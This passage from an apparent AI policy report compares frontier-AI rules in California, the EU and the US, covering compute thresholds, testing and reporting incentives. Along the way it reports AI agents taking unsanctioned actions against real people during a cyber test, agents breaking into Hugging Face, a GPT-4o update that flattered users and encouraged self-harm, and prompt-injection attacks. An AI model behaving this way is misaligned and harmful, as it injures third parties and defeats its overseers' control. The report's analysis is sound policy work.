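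The result would be different if the company had only adapted someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest asking whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning uses far less than that. This rule helps far more small firms than any of the reliefs in the table, because few small firms train large models from scratch. It also avoids the uncertainty that California's wording creates.

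### What the two approaches protect and cost

The European approach avoids a gap that California's revenue threshold leaves in safety coverage. A model stays in the upper tier even if its developer has few staff or little revenue, so a small laboratory with a leading model still has to evaluate it. The Act also covers a wider range of harms than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

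Companies like the one in the example bear the cost. A $2 million compliance cost would be about 7% of its $28 million computing bill, compared with 1.4% for a developer that trains at 10^26 operations. If testing, security and reporting also occupy four people, that is a tenth of its staff. California's approach spares the company all of this, but if its model is dangerous, the state may not find out until after the model harms someone.

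The earlier cost-benefit rule gives a rough idea of when the European duties are worthwhile. Assuming the company has a turnover of $10 million and the net benefit is still one cent per dollar of output, regulating everyday harms is worth $100,000. Reducing the risk of disaster must then be worth the other $1.9 million of the duties' cost. For a $1 billion disaster, that means lowering the probability by 0.19 percentage points.

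That seems too much to expect if the model is no more capable than others that anyone can already download, since a terrorist could use one of those instead. It is more plausible if the company has found a training method that gives its model unusual abilities. But nobody can reliably tell these cases apart without testing the model. A sensible compromise might be to run a short set of tests on every model just above the threshold and apply the full duties only to those that do well. The right to contest the classification could work this way if the Commission accepted a modest set of test results as sufficient.

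Most criticism from small firms concerns the rules for high-risk products. *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, reports members' concern that these rules were disproportionate for them. ACT welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of the complaints but says that gaps remain. The EU partly concedes the argument in the Omnibus's preamble, acknowledging that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. Both problems affect firms of all sizes, but a small firm without a legal department probably finds it harder to prepare for rules that are still incomplete.

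Safety researchers worry more about what the compute threshold leaves out. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the Act counts only the operations used in training, although a model can also become more capable with more computing power for each answer. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might then need only 10^24. A small company could keep its training compute at 9 × 10^24 operations, spend heavily on running the model and avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

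Like Bommasani and colleagues, Ansari would keep training compute only as a first screen. The EU can follow that advice more easily than California because it can designate a model on grounds other than compute. But a provider in the lower tier doesn't have to test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents, so the Commission would have to get much of its evidence from someone other than the provider.

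## What does a regulator learn from reports when no evaluation is required?

A regulator who relies on reports learns that a model is dangerous only if the developer tests for the danger, the test detects it, and the developer reports the result. A lower tier without mandatory evaluation lets the developer decide whether to test. Without testing, even an honest developer has nothing to report until something goes wrong.

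Take two small developers, each with a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither knows it yet. Suppose each has a 0.5 chance of testing for this, a test has a 0.8 chance of finding it, and a developer that finds it has a 0.9 chance of reporting it. The chance that one model's danger reaches the regulator is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

With two such models, the regulator would hear about 0.72 dangers on average. If the law made both developers test and nothing else changed, that figure would double to 1.44. The chance of hearing about neither model would fall from 41% to 8%, assuming the developers act independently.

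These numbers are illustrative, but they help compare remedies. If every developer reported what it found, the expected number would rise from 0.72 to 0.8. If every test worked perfectly, it would rise to 0.9. Mandatory testing would raise it much more, because half the developers in this example never test their models. If 95% of small developers already tested their models, a mandate would add very little.

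The gain from mandatory testing could also be smaller because a developer that tests only when forced to may do it badly. If the extra tests caught the danger only 40% of the time, the regulator could expect to hear of 1.08 dangers instead of 1.44. The assumed 90% reporting rate is also generous for California, where a smaller developer's transparency report need not mention risk. If only 30% of developers volunteered a bad result, the regulator could expect to hear of 0.24 dangers without mandatory testing and 0.48 with it. A testing mandate therefore needs a duty to report the results.

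The regulator also has to decide what to infer when it receives no report about a model. Suppose one in ten small developers' models is dangerous and tests never raise false alarms. With the original figures, a model with no report still has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous. If every developer had to test, that chance would be 3%.

### Why a developer might choose not to test

A duty to report known results can make a developer less willing to find things out. Let q be the chance that a test reveals a danger, C the cost of the test, V what the developer saves by learning of the danger early, and R what it loses by having to report it. A developer that cares only about money will test when

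q × (V − R) > C

Suppose q, the chance that the test finds a danger, is 10%, the test costs $200,000 and early discovery saves $5 million. Without a reporting duty, the test has an expected benefit of $500,000, so the developer runs it. If the developer must report a danger, and doing so costs $4 million in delays and lost customers, the expected benefit drops to $100,000 and the developer skips the test. The regulator then learns nothing, and the developer misses any problem that it might otherwise have fixed quietly.

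Laboratory experiments suggest that people do behave this way. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews earlier research on people, including versions of the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide money with another. Participants used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair. But a company's release decision is very different from a game, and there is little direct evidence about AI developers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) mentions only that failing a safety evaluation might harm a company's reputation.

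The threat of lawsuits can give a developer more reason to test its model, because a court may consider it negligent if it never did. But a developer that found a danger and released the model anyway may look even worse, so a lawyer could advise against testing to avoid creating that evidence. Liability is a weaker motive for a small company that could pay only a fraction of the damages.

Customers may be a stronger influence. A bank that buys access to a model can ask for test results and go elsewhere if the developer has none, though it may care more about data leaks than about biological weapons. People who download a free model have much less bargaining power. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, but a developer can sometimes protect its reputation by keeping quiet.

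Whistleblowers help mainly when a developer knows about a danger and hides it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that the state's expert working group emphasised protections for them. But if a developer never runs a test, its employees have no results to reveal. In California, a researcher whose employer refuses to test can still report a "specific and substantial" danger, though it is hard to be specific without test results.

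Legislators could also lower R by letting developers report bad test results to the government confidentially. This might reduce the cost of reporting from $4 million to $1 million. The test in the example would then have an expected benefit of $400,000, so the developer would run it. The regulator would learn more as a result, although the public would learn less.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

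The US government briefly imposed a reporting duty on AI developers regardless of company size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, applied to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of relevant red-team tests.

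The order directed a federal agency to write guidelines for such tests, but it did not clearly require private developers to run any. A developer that had done no testing could report its training run and security measures, and officials would still know little about what the model could do.

Unlike the three state laws, the order required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity, which gave officials a way to notice a developer that had failed to report. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished them. The order therefore left little public evidence about how useful the reports were.

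### What developers publish about their tests

Surveys of what developers disclose rarely sort them by revenue, so they offer only indirect evidence about companies below California's threshold. The 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. If the other four did no such testing, the chance of testing would be 0.43 even among these prominent developers, so a guess of 0.5 for small ones is not obviously pessimistic.

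Company size doesn't explain the difference very well. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes a clear divide between the same three companies and Z.ai, xAI, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Meta and Alibaba could easily afford to test their models and publish the results. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the highest grade, Anthropic's, was only a C+. The grades also reflect much besides testing, such as governance.

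The July company notes in Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) list one developer's 22-page technical report, which contains nothing on safety evaluations. Anthropic, by contrast, published a 29-page alignment assessment and a separate 25-page report on its safeguards for Claude 4 Opus. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that xAI says it commissioned outside tests but doesn't name the testers, so readers can't judge their independence.

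Disclosure is especially sparse for models whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss reported tampering evaluations, which test whether users can remove a model's safeguards or add harmful abilities through further training. The other nine families included models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba as well as from less wealthy organisations. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a technique without mentioning it, but a regulator who has only the documentation can't tell whether it did.

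A regulator may not learn much from a long safety section. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety language in model cards depends more on who developed the model than on its popularity or technical features. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content", which would be true of almost any language model, without explaining how they tested it or when its safeguards fail.

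Leading developers omit important details too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used a reporting standard called STREAM to assess recent reports on chemical and biological tests. All the reports were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions used to draw out a model's abilities. Without knowing those conditions, a regulator can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a capability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it. Developers could privately give a regulator the biological test questions that they have good reason not to publish.

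Some smaller companies publish more than the law requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including smaller ones such as Magic and Cohere. A policy shows how a company intends to handle dangerous capabilities, but a regulator would still need test results to know whether a particular model has them.

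### What government testers found

Governments can make up for some of the missing evaluations by testing models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both done so. Their best-documented cases involve Chinese developers, some of them large, so these cases are only indirect evidence about small developers.

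One assessment covered GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company worth about $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026. CAISI ran its own tests of the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and also used the results Z.ai had reported. CAISI and its British counterpart later described GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the best US models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

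The institutes published these findings on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This sequence shows that officials can learn about a risk before an irreversible release and still be unable to change the outcome. The findings don't show that Moonshot had concealed anything.

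A developer can also mislead with accurate numbers. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like one released eight months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one benchmark and attributed the gap between the two estimates to tests that DeepSeek had not included. DeepSeek overstated its model's abilities, but a developer could choose tests just as selectively to make a model look harmless, and a ban on false statements would not necessarily prevent this.

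Government tests aren't a dependable substitute for tests by developers. Officials can buy access to a commercial model or download an open one, but they can't test a model that a developer uses only internally unless the developer cooperates. Political pressure can also interfere. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, asked for an explanation of public reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST, its parent agency, announced the results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". CAISI may have done the tests well, but a neutral laboratory wouldn't present its results that way.

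### Why incident reports come late

Incident reports partly make up for missing evaluations because they don't depend on a developer testing its model. A small laboratory that has never evaluated its model must still report the theft of the model's weights if the theft hurts someone. Real incidents also reveal problems that tests miss. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. No test before release could have observed these attacks.

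But these reports arrive after the incident, and only if someone notices it. *The Watchtower Imperative* also cites a figure of 9% for small firms that actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy and misuse, compared with a little under half of organisations overall. Frontier laboratories probably do better than a typical small business. Still, a reporting deadline that begins when the developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look for one.

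Even experts can be slow to notice incidents. UK AISI described one in which it gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had taken 19 such actions. An institute that specialises in testing AI missed these actions while they were happening, so a laboratory of 60 people could miss them too.

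The delay matters more when the developer cannot undo its release. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update encouraged self-harm and flattered users excessively. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not recall. A report about a dangerous open-weight model can still warn potential victims.

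The reports may also contain too little information. The FRONTIER Act requires them to include only the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything the Commerce Department adds by regulation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, argues that California needs to ensure that developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation, since officials relying on incidents alone would have to wait for harm to occur.

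### What the government could do with a report

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a report could lead to an emergency order. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover every frontier developer, including those in the base tier.

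The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis and would last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it with a new finding. Breaking either order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

These powers would be useful only if the secretary knew about the danger. The licensed organisations that assess very large developers would have to tell the secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it. Nobody would have this duty for large or base-tier developers. A large developer's yearly compliance auditor might notice a danger, but the bill doesn't require the auditor to report it to the secretary.

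Developer C from the earlier comparison stays in the base tier despite spending $4 billion a year on AI. If it used a dangerous model internally, the secretary could order it to stop, but would probably never consider doing so unless the developer reported an incident or an employee spoke up.

An incident report might not settle the question either. Critics point out that the bill gives officials no investigative powers, such as the power to demand documents or summon witnesses. After an incident, the new under secretary could at least order an extra assessment for a very large developer, but for a base-tier developer, officials would have to rely on voluntary cooperation or test the model themselves if they could get access to it. The developer could challenge a provisional order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to support it with adequate evidence.

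Members of the public could also file confidential incident reports. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from anyone else. So if the government's only warning came from an employee of developer C, the under secretary could ignore it.

### What basic reports are still good for

Even if a report contains no test results, officials learn from it who has released a frontier model, when, and how to contact the company, which is enough to arrange a test of their own. The reports form an incomplete register because they leave out models that developers keep for internal use. Extending the FRONTIER Act's formal register to the base tier would cost each company very little, and officials would know about developers like C before an incident.

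Reports also create a dated record. If a model later helps someone commit a crime, investigators can compare what happened with the uses and restrictions the developer announced at release. Under the House bill, a developer would have to keep anything it redacted for at least five years. This makes it harder for the developer to change its account after a disaster, although basic details such as supported languages don't show what it knew.

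A written statement can support a claim that the developer lied. If a laboratory states that its model gave no useful help with pathogens, and its own tests showed otherwise, prosecutors have a specific false statement to prove. But a developer that never tested its model can truthfully write that it knows of no dangerous capabilities. The House bill also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

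Legislators could make the basic report much more informative with a small change: requiring each developer to state whether it had tested for specified dangers, even if the answer was no. In the earlier example, a model had a 6.6% chance of being dangerous if the regulator had heard nothing about it. If developers answered truthfully, the regulator could separate untested models, which had a 10% chance of being dangerous, from tested models with no reported danger, which had a 3% chance. Officials could then test the first group themselves, and could check whether developers that claimed to have run tests had done so.

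## Which capable models end up in the lower tier or outside it?

Public estimates place no developer in California's lower tier. Every company likely to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations also appears to earn more than $500 million a year, which puts it in the upper tier. Most capable models that aren't subject to the upper-tier duties were trained with less computing power, so their developers fall outside the law altogether. The revenue threshold has so far mattered less than the compute threshold, but that could change as training gets cheaper.

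### Who has passed 10^26 operations?

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released seven months before California passed its AI safety law, took 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train, which is above the law's threshold of 10^26. Even GPT-4, from March 2023, took about a fifth of the threshold. Some summaries of the law wrongly claim that no model has reached it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, for example, describes the threshold as "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". The article also counts five to eight companies under the law, which is hard to reconcile with that description, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to.

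Five developers have probably passed the threshold. "Likely" and "speculative" are Epoch's own labels for its confidence in an estimate.

| Developer | Estimated training compute | Revenue above $500 million? | Tier in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3: 3.5 × 10^26 (likely); Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Probably, with affiliates | Upper |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 3.8 × 10^26 (likely) | Yes | Upper |
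| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Probably upper |
| Google | No estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro or later flagships | Yes | Probably upper |
| Meta | No estimate for Muse Spark | Yes | Probably upper |

xAI's revenue is the least certain of the five, but California counts affiliates, and xAI belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X.

The compute estimates are rough. A mid-2025 list from Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, while the newer table gives a figure six times as high. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 also comes from the older list, and its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 spans the threshold. When developers publish too little, Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

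Epoch's table has no compute figure for most models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But the leading laboratories spend so much that it is hard to believe they are still below the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost 1.4% of that, though much of the money goes to serving customers. Anthropic had also told the AI writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

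Officials may know little more than Epoch does. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

An upper-tier company can also release a leading model that the law doesn't cover. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of its figure for GPT-4.5. If that is right, OpenAI could release a similar model today without California requiring a transparency report for it. This may happen more often if laboratories find better uses for their chips than larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have invested heavily in algorithmic efficiency, or getting more capability from the same number of operations.

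### Laboratories with money but few sales

The revenue threshold would matter most for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has almost no customers, like developers A and C in the earlier comparison. Neither of Epoch AI's tables shows such a company above 10^26 operations. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the dataset behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) leaves out undisclosed models. A laboratory that uses its model only internally would not appear there, and it wouldn't owe California a transparency report either.

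Such a laboratory could afford the computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same is true of a new laboratory that spends $140 million on its final training run, it would spend more than $280 million on research and development computing in total. A start-up that has raised $2 billion could pay that several times over.

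Inflection, then a young start-up, reported using 10^25 operations to train its Inflection-2 model, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. A new company can evidently get close to the leaders' computing power, and a similar company today would be in the lower tier if it used more than 10^26 operations.

### Open-weight developers in China and Europe

Chinese laboratories have used far less computing power to build models that rival some of the largest American ones. The scores below come from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

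| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

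Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 score about the same, within the margins of error, although Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations to train. Part of this gap is probably due to Grok 4 using its training compute inefficiently. Transformer notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements.

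All three Chinese models were trained with less than 6% of the compute set as the US threshold. They are also below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so they would be in its lower tier unless the Commission designated them. Their developers are exempt in California because the models used too little compute, not because the companies are based in China. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) says that the law isn't explicitly limited to companies in the state and that California will likely apply it to companies that sell there.

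Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known AI developer. Epoch estimates that training its Mistral Large 2 model took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but about a fifth of California's, so the model is in the upper tier under EU law and exempt under California law.

Some newer Chinese models are harder to place because Epoch has no compute estimates for them. These include Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, as well as Kimi K2.6, which is from April 2026 and scored slightly higher than GPT-5. If one of these developers did pass 10^26, the revenue threshold might matter. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even if their average is above $500 million, some could be well below it.

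These models are cheap and often free to download, so they can have many users even when they bring in little revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that at one point in mid-July, Chinese companies made the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

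*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

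AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, such as biology. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps made in April by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By October, Epoch was reporting that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The two organisations use different tests, so this may not mean the gap has widened.

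CAISI is more reassuring about GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities it considers significantly weaker than those of the strongest closed US models.

A six-month lag gives defenders a little time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model from an upper-tier developer, and an open-weight model below the compute threshold matches it six months later. For 18 of the first 24 months after the capability appeared, anyone could get it from a developer with no duty to test for it. AISI adds that users can often reverse the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests.

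### How a capability slips under the threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose a capability first needs C operations, the threshold is T, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the capability needs C / g^t operations. It slips under the threshold when this equals T, which happens after

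t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

years. For a capability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the delays are:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Until it slips under 10^26 (US) | Until it slips under 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 37 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 23 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months | 15 months |

The EU's lower threshold keeps the capability covered about three times as long as the US threshold does. Coverage also lasts longer if the capability first appears in a larger run. If that run used 3 × 10^27 operations, the US threshold would cover the capability for as long as the EU's does in the table.

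These are the earliest dates at which a developer with the best methods could do it. Other developers may need longer, because laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

Nobody knows g precisely, but pairs of models in Epoch's table give a rough estimate. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with 2.3 × 10^24. That is a ninefold fall in operations, or about threefold a year, and slightly more allowing for Gemma's higher score.

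Comparisons that end around the start of 2026 suggest a faster fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. GLM-4.7 passed that score ten months later with less compute, which implies a twelvefold fall per year. Using Kimi K2.5 instead gives a fall of a little under sevenfold per year, although Kimi also scored 6 points higher than Claude.

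Comparing a badly chosen pair of models gives an absurd rate of progress. DeepSeek's updated R1 model matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score three months later with about an eighth of the compute, and at that rate the compute needed for a given score would fall 4,000-fold a year. Some of that difference clearly comes from the developers rather than the passage of time. Errors in the scores and compute estimates add more uncertainty, so a 3- to 16-fold fall per year seems a reasonable range, though the true figure could lie outside it.

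Comparing DeepSeek's models with each other avoids some of these problems because they come from one developer. Between December 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose from 133 with V3 to 146 with V3.2, while its estimated training compute rose by only about a quarter. The score gain is larger than that from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

**Distillation**, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can speed this up. In January 2025 DeepSeek further trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on answers from its R1 model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model of that size on 10 billion tokens would therefore take 4.2 × 10^21 operations, about 1/24,000 of the US threshold. It would cost roughly $6,000 at the chip speed and price used earlier. Producing the answers costs extra,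 and a distilled model usually doesn't match the stronger model at everything. But California's definition doesn't mention the operations that the stronger model used, so they probably don't count.

According to Ansari, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or, without any extra training, spend more compute on each answer when people use the model.

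Low prices make repeated attempts practical. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make 71 with V4 Pro. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one worked. In practice, the attempts would often fail for the same reason, and a real company might notice the first few. More attempts also don't help if the attack requires a step the model can never do.

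### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies never train a large model themselves. Nous Research and Arcee AI, for example, built Hermes 2 Theta by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 70B. Epoch estimates that training the Llama model took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, so neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would cover Hermes 2 Theta, even if the original training counted toward its total.

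California's ambiguous wording affects few companies until they can modify a model that is itself above 10^26. In Epoch's mid-2025 list, the largest finished open-weight model with a compute estimate was Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, so the question may already arise for those models. Once an open-weight model passes 10^26, a strict reading would put every company that fine-tunes it in the lower tier, while a loose reading would exempt them all.

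Neither result fits the risk well. Most fine-tuning makes a model better at tasks such as answering customers' questions and hardly changes the danger. But a company could also remove a model's safeguards, using far less computing than the original training took, and publish the new version. The original developer's transparency report would then describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one people are using.

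### How many models will pass the threshold?

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predict that far more models will pass 10^26 operations. Epoch projects the size of the largest training run, assumes that other models will be spread below it roughly as they have been since 2010, and multiplies by the expected number of notable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a 90% interval around its median forecast, while Epoch's low and high figures come from a cautious scenario and an aggressive one.

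| Forecast | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2026 | 12 | 24 | 38 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The *Trends* model estimates that 23 models were above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, close to the 24 Epoch had found. Its accuracy on the US threshold of 10^26 is less clear. It forecast seven models above that threshold by the end of 2025, with a range of 3 to 11, but Epoch was tracking only three in May 2026. The forecast may have been too high, or Epoch may lack estimates for the others. Epoch's table has many blanks, so at least part of the gap is probably due to missing data.

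These are counts of models, and one developer can train several, so 24 models might come from only six companies. But smaller companies should account for more of the models as the largest training runs grow further beyond the threshold. In Epoch's middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach about 5 × 10^29 operations by the start of 2030, some 5,000 times the threshold. By then many companies with less than $500 million in revenue could probably afford a run of 10^26 operations, and California's lower tier would no longer be empty.

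Epoch also warns that its forecasts cover only notable models. For thresholds well below the frontier, the total number of published models could be several times higher than forecast.

### The case for watching the largest developers

The record so far gives some support to legislators who focus on the largest companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI is not a low-revenue company, so a lower revenue threshold would not have prevented the incident. The two models behind April's jump in cyber capability also came from large companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

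If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, a legislator who can regulate only five companies should choose the ones that build those models. The largest developers also run many more agents than a small laboratory could, so they have more chances to have an accident.

Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks such benefits are overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal group can.

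Disclosed incidents are a biased sample, however. Large developers employ staff to monitor their agents, attract press coverage and, in California, face fines for failing to report. If someone downloads an open-weight model and uses it to attack a small business, the developer may never find out, and the victim may not know which model the attacker used. The low number of known incidents involving smaller developers is therefore only weak evidence that their models are safe.

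## What happened when other industries gave smaller firms lighter duties?

In finance, farming and labour law, lighter duties for smaller firms saved those firms money but also did some damage, and researchers disagree about how much. Some small US companies that were exempt from an outside check of their financial controls claimed the controls were sound when they weren't. A US bank below a newly raised size threshold grew very fast and then failed. French employers and American hog farms stayed small to avoid rules. The financial controls case is the most useful one for AI legislators, because the exempt companies must report on themselves but don't need anyone to verify the report.

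### Self-assessment without an auditor

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, a company's procedures for preventing errors and fraud in its accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls as well and give an opinion, called an attestation.

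Small companies have to assess themselves but don't need the attestation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes how this came about in *Internal Controls* (2013). Since 2004, companies have needed an attestation if outside investors hold shares worth at least $75 million (the "public float"). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, kept postponing the requirement for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The exemption covered about 5,500 public companies, or 61% of the total.

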